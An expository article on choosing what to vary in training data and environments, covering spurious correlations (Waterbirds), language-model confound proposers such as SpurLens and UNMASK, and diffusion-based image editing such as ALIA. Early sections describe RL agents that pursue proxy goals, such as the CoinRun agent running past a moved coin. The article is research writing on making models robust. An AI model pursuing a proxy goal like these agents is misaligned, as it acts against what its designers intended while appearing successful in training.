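# Using language and generative models to choose what varies in training data and environments

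## Why does someone have to decide what to vary?

A machine learning model learns from examples, and it can learn the wrong rule from them when some irrelevant feature happens to go along with the right answer. The usual remedy is to vary that feature during training until it is no longer a clue. Engineers have mostly chosen what to vary by hand, from experience and by trial and error. A newer family of methods gives part of the choice to generative models: a language model lists features that might mislead, or writes new training environments as program code, and an image model repaints the backgrounds of photographs. (An environment is a simulated world in which an agent, a program that acts, learns from rewards.)

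A *factor* is any aspect of an image, a text or an environment that someone could vary, such as the background, the lighting, the friction of a floor or the location of a reward. The *proposer* is the person, language model or search procedure that chooses which factors to vary. Two cases from around 2020 show why a proposer is needed.

### Waterbirds and CoinRun

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built an image dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

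A link like this, which holds in the training data but not in general, is a *spurious correlation*. The background is a *confound*, a factor spuriously correlated with the right answer. The team trained a standard image network on these pictures, and it got nearly every training image right. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the test groups weighted to match the training mix. Its *worst-group accuracy*, which is its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 60.0%, and guessing would get 50%. The average is still high because the combinations the network does badly on are rare.

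The network had learned a *shortcut*, which is a rule based on a confound (if the background is water, the bird is a waterbird) instead of the intended rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the word slightly more broadly, for any decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds has risen considerably since. Sagawa and colleagues raised it with group DRO, an existing method that minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. They found that it needed stronger regularization to keep the model from fitting its training images perfectly. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies of 91.4% for group DRO and 86.7% for another method, JTT. Group DRO needs every training image to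 be labeled with its combination of bird and background, while JTT needs those labels only for validation. Both methods therefore relied on someone having already worked out that the background was the problem.

The other case is CoinRun, a simple platform video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level, a single coin lies at the far right, and there are obstacles between them. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many different ones as its designers like. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent avoided the obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the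 level.

"Get to the right-hand end" is a *proxy goal*, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. When an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal there, the failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The reward in this example was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the failure as pursuing the wrong goal despite having received correct feedback in training.

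When the agent did collect the moved coin, it was usually, it seems, because the coin lay on its way, not because the agent was pursuing it clumsily. In a replication titled *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right.

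### What variation does

Write *y* for the label (the right answer) and *v* for a factor. To vary *v* properly is to make the label independent of it, so that

P(y | v) = P(y).

When a factor varies independently of the label, knowing the factor doesn't help in guessing the label. In the Waterbirds training set, by rough arithmetic from the published proportions, about 23% of the images show a waterbird, but the share is about 85% among images with a water background and under 2% among images with a land background. If a coin toss chose every background, the share would be about 23% on both, and the background would not help a model predict the label.

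*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) explains this in causal terms. Animals and landscapes are correlated in photographs because they share a cause, such as the country where someone took the picture. Switzerland, for example, has cows and green pastures but few camels or deserts. Breaking this link at its source would mean changing the scene itself, for example by walking a cow into a desert. If v is the landscape and y is the animal, causal theory writes this deliberate change as do(v). The animal then no longer depends on the landscape, so P(y | do(v)) = P(y). Altering stored pictures (data augmentation) can stand in for the real intervention, provided that editing a picture gives the same result as changing the scene and then photographing it.

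The corresponding practice for agents is *domain randomization*, training on many versions of an environment with the chosen factors drawn at random. As *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the engineer chooses a set of simulator parameters, such as friction or motor torque, and a range for each. The program then draws a new value for each parameter at the start of every episode.

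All this works only for the factors that somebody varies. The CoinRun agent trained on many different obstacles and layouts, but this didn't teach it to go for the coin, because the coin never moved. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove the same point for a simple case, a linear model with Gaussian noise and unlimited data, in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. Augmentations that leave the true outcome unchanged never make the bias from confounding worse, and they reduce it if and only if they disturb the features that carry the spurious correlation. The researchers conclude that practitioners may need domain knowledge to choose augmentations that do this.

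### Four conditions

For a variation to be useful, four things have to be true of it:

1. The proposer names the factor.
2. The generator (an image editor, a simulator, a program) can produce the change.
3. The change is independent of the label.
4. The label is still correct after the change.

For an agent, the reward replaces the label in the list. A method can fail at any one of the four items while doing well on the other three. Identifying which one failed matters because a better language model may improve the naming without helping an image editor that cannot draw what the model names.

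The factor that needs to vary can be harder to name than the background of a bird photograph. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where it collects apples, monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. In training episodes of 25 steps, there were almost always monsters about, so picking up shields was nearly always sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this. Episode length looks more like a bookkeeping detail than a part of the world, so even a careful engineer could easily leave it off the list of things to vary.

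However, the named attribute need not match the confound exactly. In a test on photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and the confound was gender, Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the attribute "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. A proposer that names something close to the confound may therefore provide much of the benefit. But this is one experiment on one dataset, and lipstick is a very close stand-in for gender.

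Whether a generator can make the change depends on the material. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set, with as many waterbirds on land as on water, because they pasted the pictures together themselves. They could not make more examples of the rare groups for the celebrity photographs. Similarly, an engineer can only randomize what a simulator represents.

Waterbirds also shows what independence means. The same cutting and pasting produced both the confounded training set and the balanced test set, but the choice of background depended on the species only in the training set. A generator that changes every background but still tends to put ducks on ponds recreates the same confound.

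Independence can help even when it is incomplete. The 2% of CoinRun levels helped a lot, although they fall far short of P(y | v) = P(y). Langosco and colleagues had less success in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around one corner, but the agent kept using the location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which training can leave an agent pursuing a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can lose a meaningful amount of true reward there by pursuing the proxy goal. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training, and training may stop once average return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, some policy pursues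 the proxy goal everywhere and still counts as successfully trained. For example, failing in one level out of a thousand lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.001, so training may never correct the failure. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, but domain randomization did produce it in the paper's grid worlds. Methods that choose environments by the agent's regret (the gap between the best possible return and the return it obtains) were more robust.

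The varied examples also need correct labels. Ilse and colleagues warn that an augmentation may alter the features that determine the label, and that in real applications one usually cannot check. An image editor that replaces a pond with a forest floor may also change the bird's webbed feet. Labels can also be wrong before any editing, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. CoinRun is easier in this respect because the game rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that the reward remains reliable in the unusual levels that distinguish the two goals, and they acknowledge that in practice it may not.

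### Why not vary everything?

Someone has to choose what to vary because, in practice, more variation requires more training. Akbar and colleagues advise using harmless augmentation generously, but their linear theorem, under which such variation never hurts, assumes unlimited data. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that the amount of experience an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of randomized parameters. In methods that work with groups, the number of groups also grows exponentially: five two-valued attributes and a two-valued label make 64 groups, and each group needs examples.

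Varying every aspect of a photograph would be impossible even with an unlimited budget, because there is no complete list of them. Changing some aspects would also mean the photograph no longer showed a bird. Somebody has to decide which features may change freely and which ones make the label true, and that depends on what the designers want from the model.

When two goals earn identical rewards throughout the training data, no analysis of that data can reveal which one the designers meant. In the original CoinRun levels, for example, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn identical rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a general condition, called goal-environment ambiguity, and proves that training under it may result in goal misgeneralization.

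It is also hard to predict which of two equally good rules an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a much larger study of maze agents covering over 100 training pipelines, found that shape tended to matter more than colour. It also found that goals from an early stage of training persist through later ones, so which rule an agent follows depends on its earlier training as well as its latest task.

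The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites work in which mitigating one shortcut made models rely more on others. A proposer that names only the most obvious confound could therefore leave a model relying on another.

By 2020, automatic search had already taken over part of the work, which was choosing among variations that people had specified. The algorithm of Ilse and colleagues checks which augmentations best hide the source of an image, choosing from a list of ten that people wrote, including brightness and rotation. The method of Mehta and colleagues finds the parameter values that give an agent the most trouble, within ranges that an engineer has set. Neither method can add a new kind of variation to those it is given, so neither would have helped a CoinRun designer who had not thought of varying the coin's position.

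The list therefore needs knowledge from outside the training data, which a language model might supply. Language models are trained on text about many settings. If asked what tends to accompany waterbirds in photographs, a model can plausibly suggest water, reeds, open sky and a long distance from the camera without seeing any images from the dataset. It can do the same for a warehouse robot or a hospital scan, cheaply and as often as needed. But people wrote the text it learned from, so factors that human designers overlook may also be rare in that text.

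## Can a language model list the likely confounds?

A list of likely confounds can draw on a language model's general knowledge, on descriptions of the actual dataset, or on tests of the trained model. Using general knowledge takes the least work, but it cannot reveal, for example, that one photographer took half the pictures of fire hydrants in the same car park. Descriptions of the images can reveal this, but only tests can show whether the trained model uses the car park to recognize fire hydrants.

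A proposal is *open-loop* if the proposer makes it without looking at the trained model's errors, and *closed-loop* if the proposer uses them. Many systems mix the two by having a language model name candidates open-loop, then testing a trained model to find which ones matter.

### Starting from general knowledge

The simplest request doesn't mention a class. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) asked a language model to list possible spurious correlations in classifying natural images, in one word each. The answers included background, texture and resolution. The team then asked for keywords for each, and got answers such as mountains and beach for background, rough and smooth for texture, and blurred and overexposed for resolution.

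They used these words while fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task. Besides the plain caption "a photo of a [class]", they made captions that added a keyword, such as "in the mountains". A penalty kept the fine-tuned model's response to the keyword captions close to the original model's, so that fine-tuning would not make it rely on mountains more than it already did.

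Kim and colleagues measure success by accuracy on unfamiliar test images. They fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and report that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 14.30% and average accuracy by 3.02%, although the model never trained on Waterbirds. On four altered or harder versions of ImageNet, the smaller of their two models averaged 64.4%, against 63.7% for the best rival method.

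The language model supplied the keywords, but it didn't find a kind of confound that vision researchers had missed. Background, texture and resolution are the examples of spurious features that the paper's introduction takes from earlier research, and the team says the model's answers matched what they already believed.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, ask about one class at a time. They want to diagnose multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, by finding the cues that mislead them. Their procedure runs as follows:

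1. GPT-4 lists objects, or background elements, that commonly appear in images of the class. They must be physical, visible and not part of the object itself. The team starts with 32 candidates per class.
2. A program removes duplicates and any candidate that shares a word with the class name.
3. GPT-4 answers four yes-or-no questions about each candidate. Can it exist without the class? Is it part of the class? Does all or almost all of it come with the class? Do all or almost all examples of the class come with it? The candidate stays only if the answers are yes, no, no and no.
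4. More questions remove candidates that an object detector would struggle with, such as "sunlight".
5. The detector searches every image for each remaining cue and ranks the images by how confident it is that the cue is there. The team takes the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking.
6. The model under test answers, in three wordings, whether it sees the class object in each of these images.

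The effect of a cue is the gap between two rates of correct answers:

gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue).

The same subtraction on images without the object measures how much the cue increases false alarms, which the team calls hallucinations. The cue with the largest gap counts as the main one for that class. GPT-4 only has to list what usually appears with each object, because the test determines which of those cues are misleading.

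On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognized 88.0% of objects when the main cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, did better but still dropped from 96.9% to 86.4%. The cue changed the rate of false alarms by a larger factor than the rate of missed objects. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-4o-mini reported absent objects in 5.2% of images with the cue and 0.2% of images without it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 18.8% and 1.9%.

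These gaps are overestimates, because the procedure tries many cues and keeps the one with the largest gap. Hosseini and colleagues checked for this by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For four of the models on COCO, the random gaps averaged 8.4 to 10.6 points and the real ones 14.8 to 20.4. So the cues carry a real signal, but luck and selection could account for a good part of the reported gaps. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes that people selected for their strong cues, one of the models, Qwen2-VL, had a real gap of 5.9 points, barely above its random gap of 5.3.

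Photographs with and without a cue also differ in other ways. For keyboards, GPT-4o-mini's main cue was a wrist rest, with a gap of 67.2 points. Photographs that show a wrist rest probably also show the keyboard large and in plain view, while those without one may show only a corner of the keyboard under papers. The ranking can't show whether the gap comes from the wrist rest or from how visible the keyboard is.

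### From prompt to list: "dog sled"

The prompt for the class "dog sled" asks for objects that commonly appear in images of a dog sled. In the table below, snow, goggles, jacket and collar are cues that Hosseini and colleagues report for this class. The other rows only illustrate how the filters work. The numbers are gaps in percentage points.

| Candidate | What happens to it | What it takes to list it |
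|---|---|---|
| snow | Stays. Main recognition cue for Llama 3.2 (22.0), LLaVA-v1.6 (16.7) and GPT-5 (13.3) | Common knowledge |
| goggles | Stays. Main recognition cue for GPT-4o-mini (14.7) and Qwen2-VL (2.0) | Common knowledge |
| jacket | Stays. Main recognition cue for Qwen3.5 (13.3) | Common knowledge |
| collar | Stays. Main cause of false alarms in three models (32.7 to 44.7) | Common knowledge |
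| dog | Goes, because it shares a word with the class name | Common knowledge |
| runner | Goes, because it is part of the sled | Common knowledge |
| sunlight | Goes, because a detector cannot outline it | Common knowledge |
| one sponsor's banner | Probably never comes up | The data, if many of the photographs come from one race |

Most people could have listed the four remaining cues from general knowledge, but ranking them took data. A person would surely put snow first, and only a test could show that GPT-4o-mini's recognition depended more on goggles. To study false alarms, the team deleted the parts of each image that showed the sled and asked the models whether they saw one. Collars mattered more than any other cue in that test.

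The order comes from a small test, though. Fifty images and three wordings make 150 answers, so Qwen2-VL's 2.0-point gap for goggles is a difference of three answers and may well be chance.

When the researchers put the whole list of candidate cues for a class into the prompt and warned that these cues might mislead, Llama 3.2 recognized fewer objects, both with and without the main cue. When the main cue was absent, the model's recognition rate fell from 84.7% to 63.2%.

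### Can a language model tell a confound from a description?

Evidence suggests that language models do not clearly distinguish features that make a label true from features that merely accompany it. Several methods ask a language model to describe each class, then use phrases from the description, called attributes, to train an image classifier. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined such descriptions by hand in *Black Sheep in the Herd*. They found that a language model, when asked what a mountain bike looks like, had listed trees and road as well as wheels and a handle.

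In one of these methods, the researchers judged an average of 6.06% of the attributes to be spurious across four datasets. When they told the language model to avoid spurious attributes, with instructions such as "Only focus on ___ itself" and "Do not describe other than ___", the share fell to 5.76%, a reduction of about one-twentieth.

Tian and colleagues measure accuracy on classes the classifier has not trained on. The instructions raised it from 66.07% to 66.33%. Removing the spurious attributes by hand raised it to 67.69%, so the instructions achieved about a sixth of the gain from manual removal. The experiment is fairly old, and newer language models may follow such instructions better.

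A language model that mentions trees when asked about bikes can still be a useful proposer, because a proposer needs to know what usually surrounds a bike. But if the same model also decides what must stay fixed, it may treat the trees as part of the bike. Asking "is this part of the class?" about each item separately, as Hosseini's team does, seems more promising than a general instruction to stay on topic, but neither team compared the two.

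Spurious attributes can also be useful, as trees are for identifying mountain bikes in ordinary photographs. When Tian's team used the descriptions with an untrained classifier, removing the spurious attributes lowered accuracy on most ordinary test sets, by a little under one point on average.

### Reading the dataset first

Tian and colleagues argue that a vehicle has the same parts in every dataset but its confounds vary, so one dataset may show vehicles on a highway and another in a parking lot. They therefore show training images to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, and ask it to list everything visible and say which items are part of the object. They then build a simple classifier on all the items, and count an item that isn't part of the object as spurious if it has at least as much weight in the classifier as the least important real part. For "personal laptop", this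 method identified mouse, coffee, charger and worktable. About 16 images per class were enough, and showing GPT-4V up to 64 barely improved the results.

An earlier method uses captions for the same purpose. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) used a captioning model to describe every training image. A program then collected the nouns and adjectives from the captions and dropped those that appeared fewer than ten times. With one captioning model, this left 144 attributes for Waterbirds and 442 for ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes.

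Each pairing of a class and an attribute then gets a spuriousness score. If A₁ is the classifier's accuracy on images of the class with the attribute, and A₀ its accuracy on images of the class without it, then

score = tanh |log(A₁ / A₀)|.

The score is 0 when the attribute makes no difference to accuracy and approaches 1 as the two accuracies diverge. With accuracies of 95% and 60%, for example, it is about 0.43. The score is also 0 if every image of the class has the attribute or none does, because there is nothing to compare. During training, the method builds small exercises from high-scoring pairs, in which the classifier learns from images with one attribute and then has to classify images of the same class with another. The evaluation uses worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and average accuracy on other datasets that differ from the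 training images.

Captions can produce entries that no person would list. Zheng and colleagues mention captions that call a red-and-green background a "Christmas tree", which is wrong but still groups images that look alike. Similarly, the attribute "horse" picked out landbirds against land backgrounds. An odd name works as long as it selects the right images, much as "wearing lipstick" stood in for gender in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment.

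The method can also miss confounds, because a caption yields only three or four attributes and anything the captioning model leaves out never enters the list. The researchers warn that such models may miss small changes in orientation, or differences between places, that matter in specialized fields. Dealing with the listed confounds can also make others worse. After training on CelebA, most of the high scores had fallen, but some pairs that began with low scores had become highly spurious.

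### In the data, or in the model?

A feature can correlate with a label in the data even if the trained model doesn't use it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) build the procedure in *UNMASK* around this distinction. They criticize SpurLens for comparing photographs that happen to contain a cue with photographs that don't, because this comparison measures a correlation, not the cue's causal effect.

They work with text, where it is easier to remove a feature and leave the rest alone. Their main dataset, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a classifier trained on the pairs relies on "never".

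A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers run the code on the data and keep the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another. To test a trained classifier, they have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then drops clearly, the classifier was relying on the pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

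The procedure found ten patterns in MNLI, including heavy word overlap between the sentences and negation in the second one. Two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on nine and six of these patterns, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these models because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses, so the experiment mostly confirms that the procedure works. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of its label tenfold.

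In each of two sets of film reviews, the same statistics identified ten word patterns strongly correlated with the labels. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because reviews express sentiment through words of praise and complaint. A correlation test alone would have listed these patterns as confounds, and an engineer who varied them freely would have made some labels wrong. The BERT result comes from a single training run.

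The distinction also affected accuracy. CivilComments is a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain identities correlate with the label "toxic". Ordinary training of BERT gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.97%. The researchers then retrained its last layer on groups balanced by different lists. An untested list from a language model raised accuracy to about 65%, single words that had passed the statistical tests raised it to 68.19%, and the list with both kinds of test raised it to 71.84%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups. However, the ranking depends on the training method. Under another method, a plain list of words typical of toxic comments did better than the tested list, with 69.34% against 65.96%.

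### What the lists leave out

None of these teams counted all the confounds their lists missed, and Hosseini and colleagues say they aim for precision rather than completeness. A full count requires a list that the proposer had no part in making, such as SpuriVerse, a benchmark of spurious correlations collected by starting from a model's errors on real images.

The filters cause some of the omissions. They remove "sunlight" because the detector can't find it, although lighting is one of the first things an engineer would vary. One filter gives GPT-4 "train" and "railroad" as an example of two things too closely tied to separate, so railroads are excluded as a cue for trains. This suits a test that needs photographs of trains without tracks, but a feature that almost always accompanies the class is also the shortcut a model is most likely to learn, and so the one that most needs varying in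 training. With railroads excluded, the main recognition cue for trains was a fence in all five models, with gaps of only 1.7 to 6.7 points.

Asking a different language model would help only a little. When Hosseini's team gave the same prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B, between 42% and 52% of the proposals were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's, and over 60% were at least closely related. The team takes this overlap as evidence that the results do not depend on the choice of model, but it would also appear if all three models left out the same things.

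The closest thing to a count of omissions comes from CivilComments, where human annotators had marked eight identities. Without access to the annotations, Ravuru and Srivastava's procedure found patterns covering six of them. It missed "male" and "female", which a person would probably have named first. Ranking single words by their association with toxicity found none of the eight. Their procedure also found three patterns unrelated to the eight identities: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". Derogatory language is doubtful as a confound because it is close to what "toxic" means. Frequent use of "you" is a better candidate for a confound that the annotation scheme didn't cover.

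Their method can find only patterns that a line of code can check, which excludes topic, style and most kinds of meaning. In one part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. The researchers could not tell whether that part contained no confounds or only ones that their patterns could not express.

Models improve on human designers more clearly in the number of classes they cover than in the kinds of factor they find. Hosseini and colleagues report that an earlier method, which relied on people to identify the cues, found none for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes, while theirs finds sizable cues for most of the classes they tried. These cues are mostly familiar objects and scenery.

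## How do image editors change backgrounds and contexts from text?

A language model can identify snow as a likely confound for dog sleds, but the training set still needs pictures of dog sleds without snow. An image editor can make them from pictures already in the dataset. Most current editors use a *diffusion model*, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt.

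An edit for training data has to change the background a lot and the object very little, so that the label stays correct.

### Noise, instructions and masks

One way to edit a picture is to start the diffusion model from that picture instead of from pure noise. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, add some noise to the picture and then have the model remove it. If x is the picture, z is random noise and σ(t₀) is the amount of noise, the process starts from

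x(t₀) = x + σ(t₀) z.

The noise hides fine detail but leaves the overall layout visible, so the model fills in new detail around the old shapes.

The starting point t₀, often called the strength, runs from 0, which returns the original picture, to 1, which produces a random new one. In between, a higher strength makes the picture more realistic but less like the original. Meng and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the output can move from the original, which rises with the amount of noise. They mostly used the model to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic images, and strengths of 0.3 to 0.6 worked well for this. Later researchers used the same procedure with Stable Diffusion, a text-guided diffusion model, so that a prompt could steer the new detail.

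The edit strength normally applies to the whole picture, so a setting high enough to turn a forest into a lake can also change the beak of a bird in the picture. *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) shows such an edit turning a prairie chicken into something like a parrot. In a training set, the edited picture would still be labeled "prairie chicken".

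Another approach is to train an editor to follow instructions such as "change the background to a city". This requires many examples, each with a picture, an instruction and the edited picture, and Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) had to generate these themselves for *InstructPix2Pix*. They wrote edits for 700 captions by hand and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on them. GPT-3 then wrote over 450,000 more edits, each with an instruction and a new caption.

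Stable Diffusion generated the pictures for the old and new captions. Two almost identical captions can produce completely different pictures, so the team used a technique that shares part of the model's internal computation between the two pictures. They made 100 versions of each pair and used CLIP to select those whose pictures differed in the same way as the captions.

The finished editor has two settings. At each step it predicts the noise to remove under three conditions: with no guidance, e(∅, ∅); with the original image only, e(I, ∅); and with the image and the instruction, e(I, T). It then combines the predictions:

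e = e(∅, ∅) + s_I [e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T [e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)].

Raising s_I keeps the output closer to the original picture, and raising s_T makes it follow the instruction more closely. Adjusting the two separately gives more control than a single strength setting, but neither applies to the bird alone.

To protect the bird itself, an editor can outline it and repaint everything else. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, do this in five steps:

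1. A detector finds the object from its class name and draws a box around it.
2. A segmentation model turns the box into an exact outline, called a mask.
3. A diffusion model that fills in missing parts of pictures repaints everything outside the mask to match a prompt.
4. A program pastes the original object back on top, using a slightly shrunken and blurred mask so that the edges blend.
5. The detector examines the result, and the program discards it if the detector no longer finds the object.

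Rahat's team found that repainting around a mask could still damage the object, even though the editor should have left it alone. In one of their examples, the coloured ring that identifies a bird ended up in the wrong place. They therefore generate a complete new background from text and paste the cut-out object onto it, sometimes flipped, rotated or resized. The object and the background sometimes don't suit each other, which they list as a limitation. This may not be a fault when the aim is to break a spurious correlation, because the training set lacks birds in unlikely places.

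A mask protects only what it covers, and deciding what to cover can be harder outside image classification. In a recording of a robot arm, for example, the right answer is a movement, so the mask would have to cover the arm, the object it handles and anything it must avoid. If an editor painted a vase in the arm's path, the recorded movement would become wrong even though the arm and its target looked the same.

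### From captions to edits

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, joined a captioning model, a language model and an image editor into one method, called ALIA. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the images in the dataset.
2. GPT-4 summarizes the captions as a list of fewer than ten settings, leaving out anything specific to a class. For a dataset of birds, the list included "standing by the waters edge" and "perched on a fence".
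3. The editor applies these settings to training images, which keep their labels.
4. A filter based on CLIP removes pictures that have obviously gone wrong.
5. A classifier trained on the original images provides a second filter, based on its confidence.

The filters target edits that wreck the whole picture, leave it almost unchanged, or damage the features that identify the class. CLIP catches the wrecked pictures, and the confidence filter handles the other two kinds. It discards an edited picture if the classifier's confidence in its predicted class is at least as high as its average confidence on the training images of that class. High confidence in a correct prediction suggests that the edit changed very little, while high confidence in a wrong prediction suggests that the edit made the object look like another class.

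This rule could discard useful pictures if the dataset has a confound. Suppose the classifier has learned to associate water with waterbirds. It may confidently label a flawless edit of a landbird on a lake as "waterbird", and the filter will then discard the picture as damaged, even though the training set needs pictures like it. In Dunlap's experiment on Waterbirds, accuracy rose slightly with the filters, from 70.22% to 71.40%. That difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the filters removed useful pictures.

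ALIA can also miss settings because GPT-4 reads only a few of the captions. The code that Dunlap and colleagues released picks 20 at random to fit the model's input limit, so a setting that appears in 1% of the images has only about an 18% chance of being in the sample. Current language models could read far more captions, but the settings would still come from the dataset. If no image shows snow, only a captioning mistake or an invention by the language model would put snow on the list.

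Such mistakes do seem to happen. For Waterbirds, where every background is a forest or a body of water, one of ALIA's seven settings was "perched on a car window". That setting probably came from a poor caption, but it might still be useful as an extra background.

ALIA uses a trained classifier only to discard finished edits. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), which uses feedback from the classifier to choose prompts, describes ALIA as open-loop.

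### ALIA's results after the correction

Dunlap and colleagues released the first version of the ALIA paper in May 2023. They later learned of a bug in their checkpointing code, which saves trained models, and began to rerun the experiments. In a notice in the code repository, they say that ordinary augmentation now did better than ALIA on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They also replaced a problematic dataset of aeroplanes with Waterbirds. The second version, dated 29 October 2023, has the corrected results, and the ALIA figures below come from it. The project page still has an older abstract, in which they claim gains of up to 15% and say that ALIA often beats adding the same amount of real data.

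The largest gain was on iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The team trained on 6,052 images from a subset with six kinds of animal and a class for empty images, then tested on images from two locations not in the training set. Accuracy rose from 67.51% without augmentation to 84.87% with ALIA.

However, the team says the prompts came from empty images of the test locations. This is reasonable if the user knows where the cameras will stand and can photograph those places in advance, but it means the result cannot show how well ALIA prepares a classifier for places nobody has seen.

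The size of the gain is doubtful too. When Rahat and colleagues followed ALIA's training procedure on the same task, the classifier reached 81.5% without any augmentation. Compared with that baseline, ALIA's published 84.87% is a gain of about 3 points instead of 17. Their own method reached 85.4% with twice as many added images as they used at first. On CUB, by contrast, their figures are lower than those of Dunlap's team, at 64.9% against 69.16% without augmentation and 63.9% against 72.89% with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, such as rotations, to each image. Because nominally identical experiments differ by as much as 14 points, a lead of one or two points over a rival method is weak evidence that a method is better.

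CUB has no built-in confound, so it tests whether edits help when there is no shortcut to remove. ALIA scored 72.17% in the paper's chart and 72.70% in its table, and RandAugment did slightly better in both. Adding real photographs gave 73.75%. Adding ALIA's edits helped up to about 1,000 images, a fifth as many as in the training set, and then accuracy began to fall. Adding images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost immediately.

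The team tested ALIA on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which all 874 landbirds in the training set appeared on land and all 265 waterbirds on water. ALIA reached 71.40% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, about 7 points more than other kinds of augmentation. The researchers say this is much lower than the state of the art. The figure isn't comparable with the worst-group accuracies that other researchers report for Waterbirds, because the measure and the training set both differ.

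In this version of Waterbirds, the images alone cannot show whether the label depends on the bird or the background. ALIA resolves this ambiguity because its designers decided that backgrounds may change and birds may not. They told GPT-4 to describe the settings and leave out the class, so the editor can put both classes in the same places, for example "in a bamboo forest with a green background" or "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background".

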